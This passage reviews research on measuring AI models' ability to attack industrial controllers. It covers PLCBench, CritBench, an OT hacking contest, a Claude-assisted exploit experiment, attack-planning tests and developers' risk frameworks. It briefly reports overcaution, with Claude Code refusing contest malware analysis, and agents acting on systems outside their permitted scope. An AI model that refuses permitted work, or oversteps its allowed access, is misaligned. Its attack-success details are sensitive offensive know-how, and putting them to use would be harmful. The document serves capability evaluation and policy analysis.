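The effect of the tools on the live tasks mostly suggests that models scored low without them because they could not get the protocol to work, not because they did not understand substations. A model given a function that writes a value must still work out which value to change, yet Qwen3.5 and MiniMax M2.5 went from solving under a third of the live tasks without the tools to more than four-fifths with them. Keppler and colleagues found that models without the tools often failed because they guessed at commands. The four larger models also did well on configuration files without any help, so they already knew much of the standard's vocabulary.

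The ranking of the models also suggests that live scores without the tools depend heavily on how well a model handles an awkward interface, and less on its knowledge of relays and breakers. Without the tools, GPT-5 nano solved more live tasks than Qwen3.5 or MiniMax M2.5, although it did far worse than both on files and traffic. With the tools, it came last in every group.

But the tools contain some OT skill, because a person who knew the protocols had to write them. They also leave part of the work to the model. Even with them, GPT-5 nano failed more than two-fifths of the live tasks. Keppler and colleagues report that models often tried to change read-only values, which is a misunderstanding of the device rather than the command. They also describe success on the most harmful tasks as low. This presumably refers to the weaker models or the unaided runs, since GPT-5.1 solved nearly every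 live task with the tools.

The aided score is probably the better guide to what a determined attacker could do with the model. Public software already exists for many industrial protocols, and the attackers who targeted Siemens controllers built their scripts on it. In Monterrey, Claude wrote and refined a large attack toolkit within days. The unaided score is closer to what a casual user would get. A developer who tested GPT-5.1 only without the tools would have recorded failures on two in five live tasks, most of which the model could do with a suitable interface.

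CritBench covers the second stage of an attack, operating a controller, but not the third. When a model opens a breaker, a variable in the emulated device changes and the task ends. The benchmark doesn't simulate the resulting loss of power or the response of protection systems. The emulation also leaves out the manufacturers' own firmware, so Keppler and colleagues plan to move some tasks to real hardware.

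### From network access to a physical effect

PLCBench, published in August 2026, tests the second and third stages together. Zhou and colleagues connected PLCs from Siemens, Schneider Electric, Beckhoff and Mitsubishi to four simulated processes: the single protected tank, a heater with a cooling fan, a heated tank in which level and temperature affect each other, and a group of four linked tanks. The model has to sustain an abnormal state, such as a level above 85 per cent in the single tank, or a high level in one of the linked tanks while another stays in a range that looks normal.

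Five models each made three attempts at each of the 16 combinations of controller and process, for a total of 240. Each attempt lasted at most 100 actions or one hour, whichever came first. The models received network access, a description of the process, limited readings from it, and public software libraries for industrial protocols. They had to find out which protocol the controller used and which of its many values affected the process.

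Zhou and colleagues recorded six marks of progress.

| Mark | What the model achieved | Attempts | Share of all 240 | Share of attempts that reached the previous mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | Identified the service through which the controller communicates | 191 | 79.6% | – |
| Valid read | Obtained data from the controller | 142 | 59.2% | 74.3% |
| Accepted write | Changed any value | 141 | 58.8% | 99.3% |
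| Process-linked change | Changed a value used in controlling the process | 137 | 57.1% | 97.2% |
| Disruption | Process abnormal for 5 seconds | 115 | 47.9% | 83.9% |
| Sustained impact | Full objective held for 30 seconds | 75 | 31.3% | 65.2% |

The models failed mainly at finding the service and at getting data from it once they had found it. Each problem accounted for half of the 98 attempts in which they never obtained a valid read. Once a model could read from the controller, it nearly always changed a value that mattered. Zhou and colleagues had deliberately left the controllers open to such changes, so this last finding does not apply to a plant that restricts them.

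The second large loss was the 62 attempts in which the model altered a process-linked value but did not achieve the objective. In 40 of these, the process was nevertheless abnormal for at least five seconds. At a real plant, a brief disturbance might be harmless or might trip a machine.

A test that stopped at the process-linked change would have given a success rate of 57 per cent instead of 31 per cent. This error varies greatly between models, as the counts for each model's 48 attempts show.

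| Model | Valid read | Process-linked change | Sustained impact |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 40 | 40 | 38 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 30 | 29 | 15 |
| Kimi K2.7 | 24 | 23 | 9 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 24 | 22 | 8 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 24 | 23 | 5 |

GPT-5.5, the strongest model in the study, had little trouble with the physical stage, at least for processes this simple. It achieved the objective in 38 of the 40 attempts in which it changed a relevant value, so a test that stopped at that change would have given it almost the same score. The other four models achieved the objective in only 37 of 97 such attempts. Kimi K2.7, Claude Sonnet 5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro would have scored almost equally in a test that stopped at the change, although Kimi achieved the objective nearly twice as often as DeepSeek. Measuring the physical effect therefore distinguishes models that a protocol test would rank as equals.

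GPT-5.5 is the same model that got stuck on the IT steps of Cooling Tower. The two tests differ in much more than the starting point, so the scores are not directly comparable. But anyone who took the Cooling Tower result as a sign of weak OT skill would have badly underestimated what GPT-5.5 could do with a controller it could already reach.

The results also depend on how often a model has to succeed to get credit. GPT-5.5 achieved the objective at least once in all 16 combinations of controller and process, but in all three attempts in only nine of them (56 per cent).

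### Getting a controller to respond

Almost all the early failures involved the Beckhoff and Mitsubishi controllers. The models read data from the Siemens controller in all 60 attempts and from the Schneider controller in 58. They found the service on the Beckhoff controller every time but read data from it in only 12 attempts. They found the service on the Mitsubishi controller in only 12 attempts, and read data in all 12. Only GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash ever read data from the Beckhoff or Mitsubishi controllers.

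The overall success rate of 31 per cent therefore depends partly on which equipment the researchers chose. The models achieved the objective in 58 of 120 attempts (48 per cent) on the Siemens and Schneider controllers and in 17 of 120 (14 per cent) on the other two, so a benchmark built around one brand could have produced either figure.

It is unclear what made the two controllers hard. The researchers' advance checks ruled out faulty equipment, but each protocol appears on only one device, so the study cannot separate the effect of the protocol from that of the device's settings or the quality of the public software for that protocol. Zhou and colleagues think unfamiliar protocols slow attackers down but do not give lasting protection. GPT-5.5's results support this view, since it obtained data in 16 of its 24 attempts on the two controllers.

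Zhou and colleagues also ran the four processes on a software PLC that used a single common protocol. All 60 attempts on it reached a process-linked change, compared with 57 per cent on the real controllers, and 30 of them achieved the objective. But once a model had made such a change, its chance of success was much the same, at 50 per cent on the software PLC and 51 per cent on the Siemens and Schneider controllers, where all five models made nearly equal numbers of attempts.

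This comparison is useful to developers without an industrial laboratory. A software PLC seems able to show whether a model can control a simple process, but it is easier to operate than many real controllers. Developers need real hardware mainly to measure that added difficulty. The testing itself is not slow, since the 240 attempts took 118 hours of controller time, or about half an hour each, and a program reset the equipment between them. Preparation took more manual work because someone had to load each controller's program with the manufacturer's software and sometimes change its wiring or operating mode.

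### Holding the process in an abnormal state

The models' success rate after a process-linked change varied by process. They achieved the objective in 25 of 34 such attempts on the single tank, 20 of 36 on the heater, 19 of 34 on the heated tank and 11 of 33 on the four linked tanks.

On the heater and the heated tank, models usually managed to disturb the process but could not hold it in the required state, because the control logic kept correcting for their changes. On the linked tanks, many attempts failed to produce even a five-second disturbance. Water flows from one tank into the other, so an action that raised one level could put the other at the wrong level, and the model had to manage both together. A planned physical effect requires the same kind of coordination on a larger scale.

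The models succeeded more often when they had more detailed information about the process. In a further 90 attempts, Zhou and colleagues gave them readings that included intermediate measurements, the state of the control loop and short summaries of recent changes. They compared these with 90 earlier attempts that used the same models, the three harder processes and the two easier controllers. Among attempts that reached a process-linked change, 44.2 per cent succeeded with the basic readings (38 of 86) and 64.0 per cent with the detailed ones (57 of 89). The models could already read from the controller in every case, so if the extra information caused the rise, it must have helped with the later part of the task.

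The weaker models account for the whole improvement. GPT-5.5 succeeded in all 18 attempts with the basic readings and all 18 with the detailed ones. The other four models went from 20 successes in 72 attempts to 39. DeepSeek V4 Pro improved from one success to six, and Kimi K2.7 from four to ten. With so few attempts per model, the individual gains are uncertain, but all four models improved.

An intruder who can see an operator's screen may have this kind of information, as the attackers in Ukraine did in 2015. Zhou and colleagues recommend that plants keep access to detailed readings separate from permission to change values. Their result also bears on how much an attacker needs to know about the process beforehand. Stuxnet's developers seem to have learned how centrifuges respond by testing on real ones, whereas a model in PLCBench can learn how a tank responds by changing a value, watching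 what happens and trying again.

That method suits a simulation better than a working plant. GPT-5.5's successful attempts took a median of 38 actions, and PLCBench has no operators to notice them. The instructions also identify the abnormal state to aim for and confirm that it is achievable, so PLCBench tests whether a model can work out how to produce a given effect, but not whether it can choose one.

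### An AI entrant in an industrial hacking contest

Dragos runs an annual capture-the-flag contest on operational technology (OT). According to Dragos' *Another Record-Breaking Year*, more than 1,200 teams entered in 2025 and had 48 hours to solve the challenges. One entrant was CAI, an AI agent made by the Spanish company Alias Robotics. *Cybersecurity AI in OT* (Mayoral-Vilches, Navarrete-Lozano et al., 2025), the company's own account of the contest, reports that CAI solved 32 of 34 challenges. CAI was the first to reach 10,000 points, after about five and a half hours. It led the contest between the seventh and eighth hours and finished sixth.

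Dragos, the organiser, counts 33 challenges and reports that three teams solved them all, whereas Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues count 34, including one that nobody solved. On either count, CAI missed one challenge that the three leading teams completed.

CAI's operators fetched the challenges, submitted the answers, gave it small hints and occasionally brought in other companies' models. The agent also used every official hint. Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues suggest that the hint penalties and their decision to stop after 24 hours lowered its final position. Neither can explain much of the gap to the leaders. Dragos deducted one point per hint on the harder challenges and nothing on the others, while the top three finished about 1,000 points ahead. CAI scored its last points after about 20 hours and had already tried and failed to solve the remaining challenges. The penalties may have kept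 it out of fourth place, because the fourth and fifth teams finished with 18,900 points, the same as CAI's total before deductions.

The contest followed a fictional group of attackers from a phishing email into an industrial network, and Dragos designed it to cover both attack and defence. But 63 per cent of CAI's points came from forensics, recorded industrial traffic, and a category that combined traffic with reverse engineering. Other points came from Windows event logs and trivia questions. These categories mainly test the skills of an analyst investigating a past intrusion. Nothing in the list of categories suggests that a team had to keep a physical process in an abnormal state.

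A challenge with an industrial theme may not test industrial skills either. In one challenge worth 400 points, CAI found the flag by searching an ordinary Windows program for readable text. The analysis took under five minutes and required no knowledge of control systems.

Analysts' skills can still help an attacker, who can learn from recorded traffic which devices a plant uses and what they do. The attackers in Poland searched stolen files for similar information. Of CritBench's 81 tasks, 60 test this kind of work on files and traffic. But a high score on them does not show that a model could use the information to operate equipment. GPT-5.1 solved more than 95 per cent of the configuration tasks without special tools but only 60 per cent of the live ones.

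Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues acknowledge other differences between contests and real security work. Contest challenges have known solutions, don't change in response to the player, and carry no consequences for wrong answers. Their comparison with human teams is still useful because CritBench and PLCBench have no human baseline. Without one, it is hard to judge how GPT-5.5's 38 successes in 48 attempts compare with what an automation engineer, or a hacker who had never used a PLC, would achieve.

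The contest also showed that a model's safeguards can hide its ability, a problem that affects other tests too. When Alias Robotics gave some of the challenges to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, it repeatedly refused to analyse malware, even after the company explained that the task was part of a contest. PLCBench counts explicit refusals as failures, so a cautious model may appear less capable than it would be if someone bypassed its safeguards.

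### Simplified processes and older models

The processes in PLCBench are small enough to describe in a few equations. The largest has four water levels and two pumps, and each process has a single controller. A refinery or power plant has many controllers that affect one another, equipment that wears, and reactions that may take hours to show an effect. Zhou and colleagues limit their conclusions to single-controller systems and do not study plant-wide effects or equipment damage.

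The term "sustained impact" can therefore sound more serious than the event it describes. A water tank that stays above 85 per cent for 30 seconds has not overflowed. The temperature objective lies below the point at which the simulated controller cuts off the heat. These thresholds make scoring objective and repeatable, but reaching them does not show that a model could have broken anything.

PLCBench also has no separate safety system. Its protective rules run in the same PLC that the model is trying to manipulate, and they don't cover some of the abnormal states. This setup is less realistic for a chemical plant than for a waterworks, and a separate safety system might have stopped some of the successful attempts.

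How current models would perform is also unknown. GPT-5.1 has had several successors since Keppler and colleagues tested it, and OpenAI has released GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra since GPT-5.5. The jump from GPT-5.6 Sol to GPT-6 Astra on Zero Energy shows how quickly such results can go out of date. Townsend reported a Booz Allen test from October, but the press summaries do not name the models, so it does not show how current ones would perform.

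Running the newest models on the same benchmarks would answer only part of the question. With CritBench's special tools, GPT-5.1 already scored near the maximum on live tasks. In PLCBench, eight of GPT-5.5's ten failures occurred before it could read from the controller, and only two after it had changed a relevant value. A better model could raise its score mainly by getting the Beckhoff and Mitsubishi controllers to respond. To measure progress in understanding physical processes, testers would need tests with harder processes, an independent safety system, an operator who intervenes, and an objective that requires the model to work out which state would cause damage.

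## Tests of attack planning and of help to a human attacker

CritBench and PLCBench test models working alone. Attackers have so far mostly directed their models, as did the attacker in the Monterrey case that Dragos studied, and a person can correct a model's mistakes or add new ones. Measuring how much a model helps a person requires an uplift study, and no one appears to have published one for OT tasks. The nearest substitutes are an experiment in which researchers and a model attacked a real controller together, and a study of attack plans written by models.

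### Why autonomous scores do not measure uplift

Suppose a person completes a task with probability p without a model and q with one. Uplift is the difference q − p, or the ratio q/p. An autonomous test measures the probability that the model succeeds alone. If that probability is high, q is probably high too, since even a novice can start the model and let it work. But the test does not measure p. Townsend reports that AI agents moved factory equipment within minutes in Booz Allen's laboratory, which would be little help to an automation engineer who could do the same in five minutes.

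A low autonomous score is even harder to interpret, since a model may fail every attempt because of one step that its user could easily do. The penetration-testing experiment by Yu and colleagues, on an ordinary IT network, shows how much the two measures can differ. They awarded points for each security flaw a participant demonstrated and recorded who got into the internal network.

| | Average points | Average findings | Found a flaw in the internal network |
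|---|---|---|---|
| 20 testers without the agent | 26.75 | 5.6 | 3 of 20 |
| 20 testers with the agent | 65.95 | 15.3 | 13 of 20 |
| Agent alone (one run) | 76 | 22 | No |

The agent alone scored more points than the average tester who used it. It earned them on the outward-facing machines, where it kept working on an application that yielded many findings but no way in. One of the assisted testers started on the same application but saw that progress had stalled and sent the agent to a different one. From there, the agent reached the internal network.

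Autonomous scores also depend on how much computation the testers allow. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* found that scores on its corporate and industrial ranges rose with the amount of computation, without leveling off. A person who steers the model away from dead ends may get the same result with less computation.

### Adapting a known exploit to another controller

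In September 2026, Forescout described an experiment with a human expert and a model. Its researchers had previously written an exploit, a program that takes advantage of a software flaw, to run their own code on one type of PLC. They wanted to adapt it to a similar PLC from the same manufacturer, so they gave Anthropic's Claude the original exploit, the second PLC's built-in software, analysis tools and access to the device itself.

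Claude crashed the controller fairly early, but getting the controller to run the researchers' code took much longer. Claude pursued false leads and analysed irrelevant parts of the software, and the researchers had to switch to a stronger version of the model, supply technical context and direct it to the relevant part. The final session took 8 hours and 32 minutes, spread over several days, and cost $535.74 in model use. After Claude solved the main problem, it wrote two working demonstrations in only 12 minutes, which made the controller send harmless network messages.

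The time and cost cover only this last stage, not the earlier sessions or the researchers' pay, so they understate what the whole job took. No one did the same job without Claude, so they also can't show how much it saved. Forescout concedes that the same researcher could probably have finished sooner and more cheaply without AI, so the uplift for this expert may have been zero or negative. The experiment does show that a model can contribute to difficult work on a closed industrial device, and that an expert can get a result from a model that would have failed on its own. Daniel dos Santos, who leads Forescout's research, told Cybersecurity Dive that Claude "needed the researcher's help to focus on what to exploit and how".

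Because of that help, the experiment provides little evidence about novices. The researchers had discovered the flaw themselves and could tell when Claude was wrong. An earlier session had ended with an exploit that did not work, and a novice might not have known what to do next. But a novice who only wanted to interrupt a process might have been satisfied with the crash. A newer model might also need less guidance. Forescout used Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6, and by April Mythos Preview had already performed much better than Opus 4.6 on AISI's corporate range.

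The experiment also covers only the second stage of an attack. Forescout describes no process connected to the controller, so running code on it had no effect on a pump or valve. In earlier research, the company worked out how an attacker could use the original exploit to override a movable bridge's safety system, and it reports that this took substantial expertise and effort.

### What the destroyed controller shows about hardware tests

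The researchers then asked Claude to extend the exploit so that they could control the device remotely. One of the programs Claude tried on the PLC overwrote part of the device's permanent memory, and the device never worked again. An attacker without a spare would have had to stop there, so a model's help with such work is probably more useful to a well-funded group.

A laboratory that allows this kind of work needs spare controllers, and may have to end a series of attempts early if it runs out. PLCBench avoids this problem because the models it tests mostly change values in a running controller, and a program can restore those values before the next attempt. An emulator also avoids it, but may be less accurate. If a mistake would ruin the real device but not the emulated memory, the model can try again and may eventually succeed when it could not have done so on hardware.

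Claude failed at its task, so a test that recorded only the intended result would count the accident as harmless. At a plant, the owner would have lost a controller. An attacker who wanted to stay hidden would consider that a failure, but one who wanted an outage would not. Testers could record destroyed or disabled equipment as a separate outcome, whether or not the model intended it.

### The Frenos study of attack plans

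The security company Frenos published the largest set of results on industrial attack planning in October 2026. Sabin reports that the company ran nearly 17,000 tests on ten models, including 2,520 attempts to build a complete attack plan. The models received information about potential targets, such as the software that monitors water treatment, and had to work out the steps needed to reach a specified objective.

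| Models | Complete plans judged successful |
|---|---|
| Three highest-scoring models | About 90% |
| Strongest foreign open-weight model | 36.2% |
| Three models that Frenos classed as frontier | 17.9% to 31.9% |
| Strongest US open-weight model | 5.2% |

Frenos did not name the models, so nobody else can repeat the test on them or compare the scores with results from CritBench or PLCBench. The ranking is also puzzling. Sabin writes that top-tier frontier models are adept at mapping out attacks, yet the three models that the researchers considered to be at the frontier did worse than an open-weight one. The three highest scorers may belong to a still more capable class, or some models may have refused part of the work, in which case their scores would reflect safeguards as well as ability. Sabin does not say whether Frenos switched safeguards off or how it counted refusals.

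The differences are too large to be chance if the attempts were independent. If the 2,520 attempts were divided equally, each model had about 250. But 250 attempts at a few plants are much weaker evidence than one attempt at each of 250 plants, and Sabin does not say how many different targets there were.

More importantly, Sabin's account does not explain how Frenos decided that a plan had succeeded, and the meaning of a 90 per cent success rate depends on the method. Comparing each plan with a reference solution is consistent but penalises a model that finds another route. Expert review is slow for thousands of plans, and its quality depends on whether the experts include process engineers as well as hackers. An AI judge is faster but may share the planner's misconceptions about the equipment. The most convincing method is to carry out the plan on a simulated site.

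Harry Thomas, the company's co-founder, told Sabin that the researchers used a fairly simple setup to guide the models and that better software could have improved the models' performance. The results may therefore understate what the models could plan. However, the models had information that real attackers often spend months collecting, so the results may also overstate how useful the plans would be.

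### Whether a good plan leads to a working attack

A plan can be correct at every point and still fail. If an attacker has an independent 90 per cent chance of completing each of ten steps, the whole attack succeeds only about 35 per cent of the time. The chance of success is higher if the attacker can retry failed steps, and lower if the first failure shuts down the process or alerts the staff.

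The tests on controllers suggest that carrying out an attack involves difficulties that planning one does not. In PLCBench, most of the models Zhou and colleagues tested often failed to hold the process in the required state, even after changing a relevant value. In many of those attempts, a written plan to raise the water level in a tank would have looked sound. The Forescout experiment also suggests this, because errors in several of Claude's explanations became apparent only when it tried them on the device.

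Planning an attack includes choosing what to damage. PLCBench does not test this choice, and Help Net Security considers it the hard part of the attack on the Israeli food producer. A model that could find a plant's weak points from its documents would help an attacker who already had access, even if the model could not operate a controller. Whether Frenos measured this ability depends on its objectives, because a plan that ends with access to the control software requires much less process knowledge than one that ends with a broken compressor.

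Frenos or another laboratory could check how well plan scores predict whether attacks succeed by testing a random sample of the 2,520 plans. The same team could carry out both highly and poorly rated plans at a closed test site, and the laboratory could compare how often each kind works. If the highly rated plans succeeded much more often, planning tests would be an inexpensive substitute for some hardware tests.

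Research on biological risks gives a reason to check whether gains on computer-based tests carry over to physical work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) lists a computer-based study in which access to models made 57 novices 4.16 times as accurate, and a laboratory trial with 153 novices that found no significant uplift in its main outcome. The studies used different tasks and models, so the contrast does not prove that physical work removes the benefit, but it shows that a large gain on a computer-based test does not necessarily carry over to the laboratory.

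### Experiments with and without a model

Researchers can measure uplift by testing the same people with and without a model's help. Basque, Doria and colleagues did this for reverse engineering in *Decompiling the Synergy* (2026). They gave 24 novices and 24 experts two hacking puzzles each, and every participant had a model's help on only one, chosen at random. This design cancels out much of the difference in skill between people, but the puzzles have to be different enough that participants can't use what they learned from the first to solve the second.

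The novices understood the programs at almost twice the rate with the model's help, which brought them level with the experts. The experts gained little, and the model's false statements sometimes misled them when they looked for security flaws. This fits Forescout's view that its researcher might have done as well alone. However, the researchers recruited people who had already used language models for reverse engineering, including students who had taken relevant courses, so the novices were not complete beginners. The models also date from 2024 and 2025.

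Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, instead randomly divided 153 people with little laboratory experience into two groups. Over eight weeks in summer 2025, the participants worked without instruction from staff on five laboratory tasks that together resemble the work of producing a virus. One group had the internet with AI tools blocked, while the other had the internet and the leading models of the time, without the filters that normally block dangerous biological questions. The assessors did not know which group each sample came from.

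Four of the 77 participants with models completed the three core tasks, compared with five of the 76 without. The assisted group did better in four of the five individual tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant in the full sample. Hong and colleagues also tracked 22 smaller steps within the later tasks, and for 21 of them, a larger share of the assisted group completed the step. A statistical model of all the tasks estimated a benefit of about 1.4-fold, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.74 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a slight disadvantage to more than a doubling.

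This trial is weak evidence that models do not help. Hong and colleagues had expected about 19 per cent of the control group and 40 per cent of the assisted group to finish. Because so few did, the trial had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The participants may also have used the models poorly. Two-fifths of the assisted group never uploaded an image to a model, and both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

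The biology trial's design would carry over to OT more readily than its result. Much laboratory work requires manual skill that is hard to learn from a text conversation, whereas someone attacking a controller works through a computer, and an AI agent can carry out many of the actions itself. Novices might therefore gain more from a model in OT than they did in biology, but this is a guess until a trial tests it.

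### What a closed laboratory could measure

An OT trial could recruit penetration testers who have never worked with a PLC, plant engineers with no hacking experience, and people with neither background. Yu and colleagues tested only people with some practical experience of penetration testing, so they could not measure how the benefit varies with prior knowledge. Researchers running the OT trial would randomly assign access to a model within each group. They should also test the model alone and give the tasks to a few OT specialists. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) used a similar comparison of experts, unassisted novices, assisted novices and models alone.

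The outcomes could follow the stages of an attack:

- whether a participant notices the industrial equipment in a larger network and recognises what it does
- how long the participant takes to obtain a valid reading from a controller
- how accurately the participant predicts the effect of a changed setting before anyone changes it
- whether the participant can keep a simulated process in an abnormal state while a safety system and an operator respond

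The third outcome measures process knowledge directly, and participants can demonstrate it without attacking anything. Researchers could present it as fault-finding, for example by asking why a tank keeps overflowing. The fourth is closer to real harm and needs more precautions. Assessors would score both from the simulated plant's records, so they would not need to know who had used a model.

Such a trial would teach some participants skills they could misuse. Researchers could reduce this risk by inventing the plant and its protocol, but they would then lose part of what they want to measure, because a model may help most by explaining equipment that exists. One compromise is to use real controllers for tasks that only read values, and an invented plant for anything harmful. An ethics board approved the biology trial, and an advisory group that included national security experts authorised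 its publication. An OT trial could add people who run utilities to such a group.

The laboratory would also have to be physically separate from any working equipment. In Yu and colleagues' experiment, 15 of the 20 assisted testers, or their agents, acted against systems outside the permitted area, compared with 2 of the 20 who worked alone. Written instructions did not prevent this, and Yu and colleagues recommend technical barriers.

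The difficulty of the tasks largely determines how many people the trial needs. If 20 per cent of unassisted participants succeed, a standard calculation shows that the trial needs about 80 people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise to 40 per cent. Detecting a rise from 5 to 10 per cent would take about 430 in each group. A small pilot would show whether the tasks are too hard, and scoring partial progress would provide more information from each participant. With 40 people, a trial could detect an effect as large as the one Yu and colleagues found on internal access, where the share rose from 15 to 65 per cent, but it would probably miss a doubling from a low rate.

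## How developers and governments treat industrial systems in their risk frameworks

None of the three leading US developers commits, in its main risk framework, to any test on industrial equipment. A risk framework is a public document in which a company sets out the dangerous abilities it looks for in its models and the safeguards it will add if it finds them. The latest versions are Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), and Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026). All three companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) compares its members' cyber thresholds.

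A company can list blackouts among the outcomes it wants to prevent without measuring whether its model could help someone attack a power grid, because it may rely entirely on tests that contain no breaker or controller.

| Document | Infrastructure or OT as a harm | OT test | OT threshold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | Not in its thresholds | Not required | None, and no cyber threshold |
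| OpenAI, April 2025 | Yes, in a later explanation: "industrial intrusion operations aimed at real-world effects" | Not required | None |
| Google, April 2026 | Not in its cyber threshold, which refers to "high impact cyber attacks" | Not required | None |
| Frontier Model Forum, February 2026 | Yes, as a scenario: "destructive attacks on critical infrastructure" | Not among the skills it lists | None |

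### The developers' own thresholds

Version 3.4 of Anthropic's policy, in force since 8 July 2026, has no cyber threshold. Its four thresholds cover help with known types of chemical and biological weapons, help with new types, AI systems that could commit sabotage from positions of trust, and the automation of research. The policy mentions energy only as a field in which very fast research might upset the balance of power. Anthropic reserves the term "catastrophic risk" for harms on the scale of existential threats or the destabilisation of global systems, and an attack on a single plant would hardly qualify. It says it also considers other risks important and deals with legal requirements in separate documents.

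The framework version that Anthropic replaced in February 2026 covered cyberattacks. Its entry on "sophisticated destructive cyber attacks", as quoted by the Frontier Model Forum, gave unknown software flaws, complex malware and large network intrusions as examples. A general cyber test could have measured all three.

Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential*, which proposes rules for the largest developers to lawmakers, lists cyberattacks among four catastrophic risks and gives hospitals and the energy grid as examples of what needs protection. But no threshold in Anthropic's own scaling policy depends on whether a model could attack the grid.

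OpenAI has two cyber thresholds, High and Critical. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks that limit cyber operations, either by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws. One way to reach Critical is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many "hardened real world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI does not release a High model until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a Critical model also needs safeguards during development.

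The phrase "critical systems" could cover a power station's controllers, but also a bank's servers or a widely used operating system. In December 2025, OpenAI was more specific about its High rating, saying it covers models that could give real help with complex, covert break-ins at businesses or industrial sites by intruders who want to cause "real-world effects". The attacks on the Ukrainian grid would fit this description.

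OpenAI's definition of High does not require it to test for industrial intrusion skills. A model qualifies if it can help with intrusions into office or industrial networks, or if it can produce working attacks on unknown flaws in well-defended systems, so OpenAI can rate a model High on general cyber tests alone. An industrial test would matter for a model that fell short on those tests but was unusually good with industrial controllers. That combination is possible, since GPT-5.5 got stuck in the IT part of AISI's industrial range but did well on the real controllers in PLCBench.

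OpenAI may soon change this wording. In August 2026, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* disclosed preliminary evidence that the company's upcoming Astra model might meet the Critical threshold. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reported the same day that OpenAI was rewriting its whole framework.

Google has a single cyber threshold, which a model reaches if it provides enough help with high-impact attacks to cause additional expected harm "at severe scale", compared with a world without generative AI. This could cover both the destruction of a chemical plant and a wave of ransomware. Google bases its early-warning tests on threats it has identified in advance, so the framework would already give it a reason to test for an attack on a substation if its threat models included one. But the method that Google DeepMind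 researchers proposed in 2025 for measuring help with cyberattacks included no sample task with a physical goal.

In April 2026, Google added a lower tier to its risk framework for harm that is significant but not severe. The tier covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks and the risk that a model undermines human control, but not cyberattacks. An attack that cuts off heating to part of a city for two days, as in Lviv, might therefore fall below every level that Google tracks. Google says it may extend the tier to other risks.

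Google's reasoning about stolen models also applies better to IT than to OT. For a model that reaches the cyber threshold, Google recommends protection against theft slightly above the second level of RAND's five-level scale. It considers stricter protection unwarranted, partly because automated defences and social adaptation could limit what a thief achieved with the model. However, industrial sites install updates slowly, so if an AI system found flaws and produced fixes within hours, office networks would benefit long before pumping stations did.

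### What the industry has agreed on

The Frontier Model Forum found that its members' cyber thresholds had converged on two abilities: enabling people with limited expertise to carry out sophisticated attacks, and completing an entire attack without human help. The table gives five members' thresholds as of January 2026. It omits Anthropic's entry, which has since been replaced.

| Company | Ability that the threshold describes | Target |
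|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Helping a moderately skilled person find valuable flaws and automate their exploitation | None specified |
| Google DeepMind | Helping with high-impact attacks | None specified |
| Meta | Taking over a company network, exploiting unknown flaws, or large-scale fraud | Corporate networks, popular software, individuals and companies |
| Microsoft (High) | Helping a low-to-medium-skilled person carry out disruptive or destructive attacks | "including on critical infrastructure" |
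| OpenAI (Critical) | Exploiting unknown flaws, or carrying out new kinds of attack, without human help | "hardened real world critical systems" or other hardened targets |

Only Microsoft's threshold explicitly mentions critical infrastructure. But its examples of how a model might help are finding new chains of software flaws and developing complex malware. A general cyber test can measure both, so Microsoft could conclude that a model had reached the threshold without seeing it operate an industrial controller.

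The thresholds also focus on obstacles that many industrial attackers never faced. Nearly every company treats finding unknown flaws as an important marker, and several ask whether a model can defeat hardened targets. The attackers behind the 2015 Ukrainian blackout apparently didn't need a software flaw, and those who disrupted US water utilities in July 2026 targeted exposed devices. A model that falls well short of a threshold for hardened targets might still help with attacks like these.

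According to the Frontier Model Forum, the frameworks generally focus on novices and contain little about highly skilled, well-resourced attackers. States are known or suspected to be behind most of the documented attacks with physical effects. Such attackers may gain less from a model than novices do, but the Forum acknowledges that they could cause the greatest harm.

The Forum discusses infrastructure mainly in its advice on what to do before testing. It recommends that companies begin with the worst possible outcomes, including attacks on infrastructure, and work out how a model could contribute to them. It lists six skills that companies usually test: reconnaissance, social engineering, writing malicious code, finding and exploiting flaws, using common hacking tools, and operating within networks. The list does not include industrial protocols or physical processes, and the realistic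 cyber ranges the Forum describes imitate enterprise networks.

The Forum also lists nine public benchmarks that its members have cited. Amazon cited one of them, SECURE, which draws on security material about industrial control systems but tests whether a model can answer questions, not whether it can operate equipment.

A company that followed the Forum's method would probably create a test for industrial systems. The method is to identify the steps that limit attackers, check whether a model makes those steps easier, and match each threat to a particular test. In a planned attack on a plant, one such step is predicting how the industrial process will respond to a change. The Forum's suggested checks cover attack planning, unknown flaws, malware, gaining greater access within a system, and autonomous attacks on hardened targets, but not this kind of prediction.

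The Forum acknowledges that thresholds based on outcomes relate more directly to real harm than those based on abilities, but that comprehensive and realistic scenarios are difficult to define and evaluate. This difficulty applies strongly to OT, because a developer would need at least a credible simulation of a plant to measure a physical outcome.

### European and Californian requirements

Legal requirements cover cyberattacks even where a company's voluntary policy has no cyber threshold. Developers can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show how they comply with the EU's AI Act. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), a template based mainly on the code, includes cyber offence among four risks that developers must always assess. It defines cyber offence as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, "including on critical systems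 and infrastructure".

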